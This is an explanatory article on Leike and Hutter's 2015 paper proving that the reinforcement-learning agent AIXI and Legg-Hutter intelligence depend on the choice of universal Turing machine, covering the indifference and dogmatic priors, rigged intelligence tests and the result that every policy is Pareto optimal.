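# Leike and Hutter's "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (2015)

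## AIXI and the claim that it is optimal

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act in an unknown world. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and argued for years afterwards that, given unlimited computing power, no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run every program), and that a bad choice can make the agent act almost arbitrarily badly. It also proves that the usual measure of AIXI's intelligence depends on the same choice, and that every possible way of acting satisfies Pareto optimality, another sense in which AIXI was supposed to be optimal.

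Hutter, who invented AIXI, helped undermine the claim that it is optimal. He and Jan Leike, his doctoral student at the Australian National University, published the result at the Conference on Learning Theory in Paris in July 2015.

### Environments, values and the mixture

In the model, the agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy (π) maps each history of actions, observations and rewards to the next action. An environment (ν) specifies the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything the agent has done and seen.

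Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that most reinforcement learning theory assumes the next observation depends only on the last observation and the action just taken. AIXI drops this assumption, so its environments may depend on the whole past. They may also contain traps, where one wrong action loses the agent all later reward. The only requirement is that some program can approximate the environment's probabilities from below, which is a weak form of computability.

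Rewards stretch into an endless future, so the theory discounts them. Step t carries a weight γ_t, and the weights have a finite sum. Write Γ_k for the sum of the weights from step k onwards. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is then

V = (1/Γ_1) × the expected sum of γ_1·r_1 + γ_2·r_2 + γ_3·r_3 + …

which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ_t = 2^−t. Everything after the tenth step then contributes at most 1/1024 to the value, and two policies that agree for ten steps have values within 1/1024 of each other in every environment. In general the gap after k shared steps is at most Γ_{k+1}/Γ_1, a small lemma that does a lot of work in the paper's proofs.

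If the agent knew its environment, the best policy would be the one with the highest value there. It does not know, so Hutter took the Bayesian way out and averaged over all the candidates. The universal mixture is

ξ = the sum over all environments ν of w(ν)·ν, with w(ν) = 2^−K(ν).

Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment ν, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits long gets weight 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, traces the idea to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's advice to prefer the simple ones. More generally, any assignment of positive weights to all the environments counts as a universal prior if the weights sum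 to at most 1.

AIXI is any policy that has the highest possible value in ξ. At the start, that value is the weighted average of the policy's values in the individual environments. As a history h builds up, Bayes' rule changes each weight to w(ν)·ν(h)/ξ(h), so an environment loses weight if it gave the actual observations a low probability, and its weight falls to zero if it gave them zero probability. The agent then plans to the end of its life, averaging over possible observations and maximising over its possible actions. No computer can do this exactly, and Hutter always treated AIXI as an ideal for practical programs to approximate.

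A toy example shows how the weights determine an action. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, and there are only two possible environments, Bonus and Trap. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. In Bonus, the right lever gives a reward of 1 at every step. In Trap, a single pull of the right lever makes the reward 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. Suppose also that on one reference machine the program for Bonus is one bit long and the program for Trap is two bits long, while on another machine Bonus takes three bits and Trap takes one.

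| Policy | Value in Bonus | Value in Trap | Value in the mixture, first machine (weights 1/2 and 1/4) | Value in the mixture, second machine (weights 1/8 and 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The agent pulls right with the first machine and left with the second. Mixed strategies do no better here. Neither prior is wrong in itself. The first agent does badly in Trap, and the second misses half the available reward in Bonus. The second agent will also pull left forever in both environments, because the left lever gives identical results in each and so its observations never change their relative weights.

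### Why the choice of machine looked harmless

Two or three bits determined the outcome in that example, but they would be negligible in the theory of prediction that AIXI is based on.

Ray Solomonoff, who founded that theory in the 1960s, defined the probability M(x) of a binary string x as the chance that a universal machine, running a program chosen by coin flips, prints output that begins with x. The predictor picks whichever next bit M makes more probable. Suppose a deterministic program generates the true sequence, and the shortest such program has K bits. The coin flips produce that program with probability 2^−K, so M assigns every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^−K. That probability is also the product of the probabilities M assigned to the successive bits. When the predictor is wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so every error at least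 halves the product. Since the product never falls below 2^−K, the predictor makes at most K errors on an infinite sequence.

One universal machine can imitate another if it first reads a translating program, called a compiler, of some fixed length c. The shortest program for any object on the first machine is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest program on the second. The same holds in the other direction, with the other compiler. This result, the invariance theorem, means that changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that depends only on the two machines. If a sequence has complexity 100 on one machine and the compiler takes 50 bits, changing the machine raises the bound on errors from 100 to at most 150, however long the sequence runs.

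The constant can be large. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for any short string and any finite continuation, some machine predicts exactly that continuation. It replies that the predictions become independent of the machine as the data grow, and that putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the string can speed this up. Most of the field has been content with this sort of answer. *Realism about the external world* (2026) still describes the usual practice in algorithmic information theory as treating the choice of machine as largely insignificant and proving only theorems that hold for every machine.

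The same reassurance seemed to apply to AIXI. Its mixture is Solomonoff's with the agent's actions added as an input, and Hutter carried over the main convergence theorem almost unchanged. The theorem shows that the mixture's probabilities approach those of the true environment along the history that actually occurs. Hutter wrote in 2003 that the actions are "pure spectators" in that proof. In the same article, he acknowledged that AIXI "(slightly) depends on the choice of the universal Turing machine", but listed this among the unimportant details.

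A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed right, so it can learn from each error, but an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. The agent stuck on the left lever makes perfect predictions about that lever, but it estimates the value of pulling right at 0.2, when the true value in Bonus is 1. It never corrects this estimate because it never pulls the right lever.

Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI's choices approach those of an agent that knows the true environment only if the mixture converges for the actions AIXI doesn't take as well as for those it does. In some relevant environments, it does not. He also gave two examples of how much harder acting is than predicting.

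In one example, exactly one action out of a large number N earns any reward, and the agent can only try them in turn. It may fail N − 1 times, where N is roughly 2 to the power of the environment's complexity. With a twenty-bit secret, the agent can fail about a million times, whereas a predictor would make about twenty errors. In the other example, already present in 2000, the first action leads either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever, and a second environment swaps the two outcomes. No agent can do well in both. Hutter argued that this limits every unbiased agent and so doesn't count against AIXI. That is fair but incomplete, because in hindsight the example already shows AIXI's dependence on the reference machine. If those two environments were the only candidates, AIXI would pick the action favoured by the one with more weight, and the reference machine determines which one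 that is.

### What Hutter had proved and what he had claimed

Hutter used his boldest wording first, in the abstract of his 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He promised "strong arguments" that his model is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The 2003 article repeats the phrase, now using the name AIXI. The "main claim" in both texts is more guarded. Hutter *expects* AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could solve or learn things significantly faster, counted in steps of interaction. He never offered this as a theorem, and the theorems that existed before 2015 were weaker.

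Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher weighted average value than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that average. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as only a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

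Hutter also proved that AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal. This property is meant to rule out a rival that gains a lot in many environments and loses a little in a few. But when gains and losses are weighted by the universal prior, it only requires having the highest weighted average value, which AIXI has by definition. Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a formal measure of intelligence, is the same average, so AIXI has the maximum score if the measure and the agent use the same reference machine.

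The remaining result, which Leike and Hutter call on-policy convergence, is about learning. With probability 1, the value that AIXI's mixture predicts for AIXI's own policy converges to that policy's actual value in the true environment. Their paper doesn't undermine this result, which holds for any universal prior and is a substantial theorem about an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. But it doesn't show that the policy is any good, since even the agent with its hand on the left lever satisfies it from the first step.

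Hutter proved a stronger property, self-optimisation, for variants of AIXI on narrower classes of environments. Self-optimisation means that the average reward approaches the best achievable in the true environment, and the proof covers classes where some policy achieves this. No policy achieves it on the class of all computable environments, because of the traps. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails even a weaker requirement of this kind on the full class.

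The general tone nevertheless stayed confident. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined", and contrasts it with Bayesian statistics, "which leaves open the choice of the prior". According to the survey, one may fix "any reasonable" universal machine, and the agent's actions follow. The survey does not define "reasonable", so the choice of prior is as open as in the rest of Bayesian statistics, except that it is made by choosing the machine.

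Hutter had been more careful three years before, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). There he admits that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking" for AIXI, and lists identifying "natural" universal machines as the most important open problem in universal induction and probably the hardest. In a separate entry on AIXI, he concedes that, strictly speaking, AIXI is essentially unique only if it is essentially independent of its parameters, including the universal machine. He writes, "I expect this to be true, but it has not been proven yet."

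One could also call AIXI optimal by construction, as statisticians accept the Bayesian solution to a simple gambling problem once they have accepted its prior. Hutter called this the "easy way out". No theorem can refute the claim, but it then depends entirely on the prior, and so on the universal Turing machine that defines the prior.

At the end of the 2009 article, Hutter ranked his 28 open problems by importance and interest. He put finding natural machines second and whether AIXI depends on its parameters last. Leike and Hutter settle that last problem for the universal machine. Contrary to what Hutter expected, AIXI has no invariance theorem, which they prove by constructing priors under which AIXI fails.

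## Two universal priors that make AIXI behave badly

Leike and Hutter construct two universal priors that make AIXI behave badly. The indifference prior leaves an agent with a finite lifetime no reason to prefer one action to another. The dogmatic prior makes AIXI stick to an arbitrary computable policy, even a bad one, whether its lifetime is finite or infinite.

### The indifference prior

An agent has a finite lifetime m if its discount weights are zero after step m, so later rewards do not affect its value. For any finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which every policy has the same value. They use the coin-flip version of the universal mixture, in which the reference machine runs a random program with the agent's actions as input.

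In this example, the agent acts once and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads one extra bit in front of each program. If the bit is 0, it runs the program as the old machine would. If the bit is 1, it first swaps the agent's action for the other one. Every old program p therefore has two versions on the new machine, 0p and 1p, each one bit longer than p and with half its weight. Whichever action the agent takes, programs with half of the total weight respond as if it had taken action 0, and the rest respond as if it had taken action 1. If the expected reward on the old machine was 0.9 for action 0 and 0.2 for action 1, it is 0.55 for both on the new machine.

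For a longer lifetime of m steps, the machine reads m extra bits and uses one at each step to determine whether to swap the two actions. The agent cannot learn the swaps, because each step uses a new bit and the earlier steps contain no information about it. The first m observations and rewards therefore have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, and nothing after step m matters to it. If there are more than two actions, the machine rotates them instead of swapping.

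The new machine is still universal, since a program with m zeros in front of it runs as before. But every policy now has the highest possible value in the mixture, so every policy counts as AIXI. The agent's actions depend only on how it breaks ties, which the definition of AIXI leaves open.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. It also works only for the lifetime they built it for. A machine that scrambles ten actions does nothing to the eleventh, so the theorem does not hold for an agent that uses the same machine but lives for twenty steps. They note a similar weakness in prediction, where Solomonoff's bound of K errors does not limit errors in the first m steps if K is larger than m.

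### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which the next action of π is the only optimal action whenever two conditions hold: the agent has followed π so far, and the value that ξ gives to continuing with π is greater than ε.

The policy can be arbitrarily foolish. Leike's lecture slides, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), use the example of an endless loop that does nothing. A commenter in *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, proposed an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid".

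The proof depends on a single environment, ν. While the agent obeys π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. At the first action that differs from π, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, whatever the agent does next. Leike and Hutter call this "hell", and they named the prior after the way it makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. The new mixture is

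ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

This is still a universal mixture. Every environment keeps a positive weight, ε/2 times its old one, and the total is at most ½ + ε/2, which is below 1 when ε is below 1. The environment ν must also belong to the class, so the proof needs π to be computable. A program can approximate ν from below only if it can check each of the agent's actions against π. On the corresponding universal machine, ν has a program about one bit long.

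Now suppose the agent has obeyed π throughout a history h. Since ν copies ξ as long as the agent obeys, both give h the same probability, and Bayes' rule gives

- weight of ν after h = ½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)
- weight of ξ after h = (ε/2) / (½ + ε/2) = ε/(1 + ε).

Neither formula depends on the history, so the weights are the same after a million obedient steps as at the start. The agent still learns a good deal in the meantime, because ξ contains all the computable environments and their relative weights shift with the evidence. But the same shifts occur in ν, so nothing the agent sees while obeying can lower ν's weight.

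If the agent continues with π, its value is the same under ν and ξ, and therefore under ξ′, and by assumption this value is greater than ε. If the agent deviates, its value is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

With ε = 0.01 and an agent that expects 0.3 from obeying, the numbers are as follows.

| Part of the mixture | Weight after any obedient history | Value of obeying π | Value of deviating |
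|---|---|---|---|
| ν | 0.990 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ξ | 0.0099 | 0.3 | at most 1 |
| ξ′ as a whole | 1 | 0.3 | at most 0.0099 |

The agent obeys even if ξ assigns probability 1 to any other action bringing the maximum reward forever. A single deviation would usually reveal the mistake, because ν gives probability zero to any nonzero reward after a deviation, so one such reward would reduce ν's weight to zero. But under ξ′ deviating lowers the expected value by about 0.29, so the agent never does it.

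### When the agent obeys and when it breaks out

The theorem shows that some universal priors are dogmatic, but not that all of them are, or that the prior from any ordinary programming language is. It also does not cover an agent that has already deviated from π, for example because somebody overrode its controls for a step.

If following π goes badly enough for long enough, the agent's expected value from obeying can fall below ε, here 0.01, and the theorem no longer applies. Suppose that value falls to 0.005 while some other action has value 0.8 under ξ. Deviating is then worth about 0.0079, which is more than obeying. The LessWrong commenter describes this escape from the prior, and adds that if ε is small enough, it may be impossible in practice to punish the agent consistently enough, because an occasional stray reward would keep its expected value above ε. Leike and Hutter conclude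 that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow π if π keeps producing rewards that stay bounded away from zero.

Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to sequence prediction, a task Solomonoff's predictor does very well. At each step the agent guesses the next bit and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. It earns 1/3 on average, far above ε, so AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets one bit in three right, while random guessing would get half. The agent's mixture learns to predict the rewards that π brings, so on two steps out of three the agent comes to expect a reward of 0 for its guess. It makes the guess anyway because it assigns about 99% probability to the other guess leading to hell.

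An agent that looks only one step ahead can still deviate from π. Leike and Hutter write that it is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it", and Hutter had already shown that AIXI with this horizon succeeds at sequence prediction. The agent ignores the rewards that π will bring later, so when it expects π's guess to be wrong, obeying is worth almost nothing to it and the theorem's condition fails. Even a weight of 0.0099 on the possibility that the other guess earns a reward is then enough to make it deviate.

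The same construction can keep AIXI on any one of a row of levers, provided that lever has a non-zero expected reward, or in any loop that gives some reward. Leike and Hutter extend the point to Bayesian agents in general, including those that consider far fewer environments than AIXI does, if one may reweight the prior freely. The notable exception they name is a class of environments in which the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, and the agent can always get from any situation to any other. In such a class, the agent's value approaches the best possible if it becomes more far-sighted without limit as it ages. The class contains no hell, so no prior over it can contain ν.

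Some readers on LessWrong doubted that any of this counts as a failure. They argued that if an agent is nearly certain that disobedience leads to hell, it is right to obey. AIXI by definition makes the best choice given its prior, so its reasoning is hard to fault. But the case for AIXI assumed that more or less any universal prior would work, and the dogmatic prior is universal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn alongside other agents, still uses the dogmatic prior as the notable example of a universal prior with which AIXI does not converge to acting optimally.

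### Value from the start, and finite lifetimes

The dogmatic theorem holds only while the value the agent expects from obeying stays above ε. Leike and Hutter derive a corollary without this condition (Corollary 8). For any computable policy π and any ε greater than 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that AIXI's value differs from π's by less than ε in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

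This result concerns value measured from the first step, and discounting makes later steps count for little. Take ε = 0.01 and discount weights of 2^−t. Two policies that agree for the first seven steps have values within 1/128, or about 0.008, of each other, so AIXI only has to follow π for seven steps. There are finitely many possible histories of that length, because the model has finitely many actions, observations and rewards. After each of these histories, π has a positive value under ξ. Leike and Hutter choose a threshold below the smallest of these values and use it to build the dogmatic prior. AIXI then follows π for all seven steps, whatever happens.

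The corollary allows AIXI to abandon π permanently at the eighth step. A more patient agent, whose discount weights shrink by only 1% per step, would have to follow π for 459 steps for the same guarantee to hold. Legg-Hutter intelligence is also a value measured from the first step, so this corollary, unlike the theorem itself, applies directly to intelligence scores.

If an agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy π there is a universal mixture under which π's action is the only optimal one at every step, as long as the agent has followed π so far (Corollary 9, "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI"). π need not be computable as a whole, because its behaviour over a finite lifetime fits into a finite table that a program can store. Unlike the indifference prior, which makes all policies tie under one mixture, the corollary uses a different mixture for each policy and makes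 that policy strictly better than the others. So we can't infer anything about what such an agent will do from knowing that it is an AIXI, unless we also know its prior.

### The 2016 proof and the Gödel prior

The original proof works only for classes of environments that contain their own mixture, because ν copies the whole mixture ξ. Leike removed this requirement in the 2016 thesis by giving each environment its own twin, which behaves like the original while the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior moves a share 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its twin. While the agent follows π, nothing it observes can distinguish an environment from its twin, so the twins together keep a weight of 1 − ε, and deviating is worth at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the split is 0.99 to 0.01, almost the same as before.

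The thesis adds a bad prior for AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs up to a certain length and runs each for a limited time. Besides choosing actions, each program outputs an estimate of the value it will achieve. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length for proofs that a program never overestimates this value. It then follows the verified program with the highest estimate.

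The Gödel prior leaves AIXItl with no verified programs. Before the new machine runs a program at step k, it spends k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. If it finds one, it outputs a promised value of 2, which is too high because values never exceed 1. Otherwise it runs the program as the old machine would.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the new machine behaves exactly like the old one. But a proof in Peano arithmetic that some program never overestimates its expected reward would also prove that the search never succeeds, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The list of verified programs therefore stays empty, however large the limits on time, program length and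 proof length, and AIXItl never takes an action.

Unlike the dogmatic failure, this one affects only the search for proofs. The ideal AIXI would behave identically on either machine, because both give the same output for every program. Leike considered AIXItl needlessly complicated anyway, and preferred a simpler approximation that converges to AIXI as its computing resources grow.

### A dogmatic agent in a gridworld

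John Aslanides, a master's student under Leike and Hutter, built a small dogmatic agent that runs in a web browser. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes the software, which runs approximations of AIXI and related agents in simple mazes. The standard maze is a 10-by-10 grid with a single dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends on it. Each step of walking carries a penalty of 1. The agent plans six steps ahead using 600 random simulations, and a run usually lasts 200 steps. With a uniform prior over the dispenser's location, the agent wanders through the maze looking for it.

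For the dogmatic version, Aslanides changed the prior so that the agent was 99% sure that the squares next to it were traps. In a trap it would lose 5 units of reward per step forever, while in the corner it would lose only 1 per step. The real maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run and never collected a positive reward.

The expected rewards explain the result. Even if the dispenser were on the next square, moving there would yield an average of 0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × 75 = −4.2 per step, compared with −1 for waiting. The demonstration uses a hand-made prior over a limited set of mazes, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test the theorem about universal priors. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter's later conference paper on the software, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, cites the theorem but gives all the agents in its experiments a uniform prior.

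## Legg-Hutter intelligence and Pareto optimality after the result

To say that an agent behaves badly, one needs a measure of good behaviour, and for agents like AIXI the usual measure is Legg-Hutter intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter based it on the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. In the notation of Leike and Hutter, the intelligence of a policy π is

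Υ_ξ(π) = the sum over all environments ν of w(ν)·V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the value of π in ν from the first step. The sum equals V_ξ(π), the policy's value in the universal mixture. Running a policy in ξ amounts to drawing an environment ν with probability w(ν) and running the policy there, so the expected reward is the weighted average of the separate values. AIXI therefore gets the top score by definition, provided, as Bill Hibbard noted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that it shares a reference machine with the measure.

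Legg and Hutter's original definition of intelligence has no discount weights. They wanted a single definition that didn't depend on a free parameter, so they required that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1. The reference machine is also a free parameter, but they thought it nearly harmless because of the invariance theorem.

Adding a constant number of bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by a constant factor. If the compiler between two machines takes 10 bits, an environment can have 1,024 times less weight on one machine than on the other. An agent that scores 0.9 on one machine is then guaranteed only about 0.0009 on the other, so changing machines can move its score across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. In sequence prediction, the same 10 bits would add only about ten errors, which hardly matter.

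The two-lever example contains such a reversal. If Bonus and Trap were the only environments, the example's mixture values would be intelligence scores, and the policies would rank in opposite orders under the two machines.

Researchers had worried about the measure's dependence on the universal machine before Leike and Hutter worked out in 2015 how bad the problem can get. Hibbard (2008) argued in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure is unbiased only under some constraint on the machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg himself, with Joel Veness, called the dependence perhaps the "most worrying potential problem".

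### Stupid AIXIs and rigged tests

Every agent's Legg-Hutter score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the environments include a heaven, where the reward is always 1, and a hell, where it is always 0, whatever the agent does. The agent that minimises expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister", has the lowest score. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring high, since replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a perfect minimiser into a perfect maximiser.

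No computable policy reaches either extreme, but computable policies come arbitrarily close (Theorem 11). With discount weights of 2^−t, a policy that copies AIXI for seven steps and then repeats one action forever scores within 0.01 of AIXI, for the same reason as in Corollary 8. This policy is computable because a program can store the first seven steps in a finite lookup table. If there are four possible combinations of observation and reward at each step, the table needs 5,461 entries, one for each sequence AIXI might have seen before one of those actions. The theorem guarantees that a suitable table exists, but not that anyone can find its entries. The same argument works for every other policy, including the minimiser.

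Leike and Hutter add that the scores can have gaps. Suppose one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell, and a universal prior gives this environment a weight of 0.999. A policy that starts with the good action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the bad action scores below 0.001. In the 2016 thesis, Leike limits this claim to deterministic policies. An agent that tosses a fair coin for its first action scores about 0.5. An agent that follows AIXI with probability p and the minimiser otherwise can reach any score between the lowest and the highest, depending on p. Leike also extends the lookup table to store approximate action probabilities, so computable policies come arbitrarily close to every score in the range.

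Corollary 13 ("Some AIXIs are Stupid") combines the lookup table with the dogmatic prior. Suppose the test uses the mixture ξ, and let ε = 0.01. By Theorem 11, some computable policy scores within 0.005 of the minimum. By Corollary 8, the AIXI for some dogmatic mixture ξ′ has a value within 0.005 of that policy's in every environment, and therefore also in ξ. So this AIXI scores within 0.01 of the lowest possible score. The same agent would get the top score on a test that uses ξ′.

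One can also leave AIXI as it is and rig the test (Corollary 14). The construction does not need a dogmatic prior, only AIXI's first action. Let ν be an environment where that action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven, and let the test use the mixture

ξ′ = 0.99·ν + 0.01·ξ.

This mixture is universal because every environment keeps at least a hundredth of its old weight. Suppose AIXI has value 0.8 in ξ, and a much weaker policy with a different first action has value 0.3.

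| Policy | Value in ν | Value in ξ | Score on the rigged test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Weaker policy | 1 | 0.3 | 0.993 |

AIXI scores at most 0.01 and the weaker policy at least 0.99, whatever the values in ξ. The same argument applies to any agent whose first action is predictable.

Conversely, Corollary 15 shows that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a universal mixture under which it scores within ε of the maximum. The proof uses the dogmatic mixture for that policy, under which AIXI has the top score and the policy's value differs from AIXI's by less than ε.

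However, the top score need not be high, because the dogmatic prior lowers the scores of policies that deviate from the favoured one without increasing the favoured policy's reward. A mixture like the one in Corollary 14 can give "do nothing" a score near 1 if that policy's first action leads to heaven, but every other policy with the same first action then also scores near 1.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

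The definition of Pareto optimality contains no weights, so it doesn't depend on the prior. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because no policy can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some (Theorem 18).

Pareto optimality does exclude some policies in a small class of environments, such as one containing only Bonus and Trap. With discount weights of 2^−t, pulling the left lever once and the right lever ever after has a value of 0.75 in Bonus and 0.25 in Trap. Pulling right once and left ever after also has a value of 0.75 in Bonus but 0 in Trap, so that policy is not Pareto optimal.

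If we add an environment where pulling right first leads to heaven and pulling left first leads to hell, "right, then left" has a value of 1 there and the other policy has 0. Neither policy then does at least as well as the other in every environment. A mirror-image environment favours the policy that starts with left. Both environments are computable, so the full class contains both, and no policy can Pareto-dominate another that has a different first action.

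The general proof has to deal with policies that agree for a while. Suppose a policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then some policy π′ does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can reach, at a time when later rewards still count. Leike and Hutter build an environment that replays the observations and rewards of this history. It then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. Both policies earn the same rewards up to that action, but π earns more afterwards, so π′ does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

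If the policies first differ at the tenth step, π's advantage is only 1/512. Even this is enough, because a policy that Pareto dominates π must do at least as well as π in every environment.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" of π, and there is one for each possible challenger. A buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action. It also has only finitely many internal states, so every policy is also Pareto optimal in many classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

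The 2015 proof covers only policies that never randomise, but Leike extended it to randomising policies in his thesis. If π and the challenger both randomise and they differ, then after some history π gives some action a higher probability than the challenger does, and the buddy environment rewards that action. Suppose π pulls left first with probability 0.6 and the challenger does so with probability 0.5. In an environment where pulling left first leads to heaven and any other first action leads to hell, π has value 0.6 and the challenger has value 0.5.

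Hutter's 2002 theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal remains true, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents, because every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which Hutter co-wrote, still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results" without mentioning this.

### What "subjective" means

In their abstract, Leike and Hutter call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", meaning that a policy's score depends on the choice of universal prior. Once the prior is fixed, every policy has a definite score, though nobody can compute it exactly, and AIXI for that prior has the highest one. The 2015 results don't affect this claim, but they refute the stronger claim that AIXI is optimal under every universal prior, because AIXI for one prior can score close to the minimum under another.

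If two deterministic policies at some point act differently after the same history, while later rewards still count, then one universal prior can put almost all its weight on an environment where the first policy does better, and another can put almost all its weight on an environment where the second does. So no ranking of two such policies holds for every universal prior. This gives some support to the further conclusion that no ranking of agents is possible.

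Anyone can still choose a universal Turing machine and rank agents on it. Leike and Hutter do not show that every machine is an equally good choice, and they describe the machines that produce their bad priors as unnatural.

Legg and Veness had tried ranking agents in practice by testing them on programs sampled at random from a simple machine based on the minimal programming language BF. In all their tests, the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small modifications to the machine made no qualitative difference. They took this success with the first and only machine they tried as a hopeful sign that it was not special. The evidence is modest, as they acknowledged, because results from small variants of one machine reveal little about very different machines. But the tests do provide evidence about an ordinary machine that nobody had designed to make an agent fail,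 which the corollaries do not.

Choosing a sensible machine would not answer every objection to the measure. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes other ways to compare agents, cites the dependence on the machine as one reason to look for alternatives. It also objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while a policy's score depends almost completely on the rest. Any universal prior has a related problem because its weights have a finite sum, so some finite set of environments has nearly all the weight, and the choice of prior determines which ones.

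Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. "Relative" is more exact than "subjective". They write that AIXI "may still serve as a gold standard for AI", which makes sense if the machine is specified. In his thesis, Leike writes that the results seriously challenge Hutter's expectation that AIXI is universally optimal, and that AIXI counts as a relative theory until someone finds new arguments for its optimality.

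### How Hutter and Legg put it in 2026

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, includes Hutter, Legg and Laurent Orseau. They state that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, and add, "This is the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". They also note that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. All of this is compatible with the 2015 paper. In their glossary, they more loosely call AIXI optimal "on average over all computable environments and tasks", without mentioning the weights. The weights matter because, by Corollary 14, AIXI's average can be at most 0.01 if the weights come from another machine.

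Genewein and colleagues also write that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice", because it follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory. Those principles give a reason to favour environments with short programs, but which environments have short programs depends on the machine. On the machine that defines the dogmatic prior, the environment that punishes disobedience has a program about one bit long, so an agent with that prior also favours simplicity.

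In a later passage on the theory's shortcomings, they write that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but that it may be more than a "theoretical nuisance" in practice. They concede less here than Hutter had already proved with Leike, because the dogmatic prior is also a problem in theory and its effect can last forever.

Genewein and colleagues do not cite the 2015 paper. They refer readers to a 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt for a full treatment of the theory and its open problems. They write in their overview that AIXI resolves the trade-off between exploring and collecting known rewards "automatically, or rather, implicitly", because it explores whenever it expects the information to lead to more reward. An agent with a dogmatic prior follows this rule perfectly and may still never explore.

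## Whether a better machine or more exploration restores optimality

Nobody would choose the dogmatic machine by accident, and an ordinary programming language is unlikely to give so much weight to a world that punishes disobedience. So one response to the 2015 results is to use a language like Python as AIXI's reference machine and consider the problem solved. Another is to accept an imperfect machine and make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior.

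### Looking for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter hope that their bad examples will guide the search for a natural machine, but "natural" is hard to define. One could require a short compiler between the proposed machine and some trusted reference machine, perhaps in both directions. That should prevent complicated and unusual environments from having very short programs.

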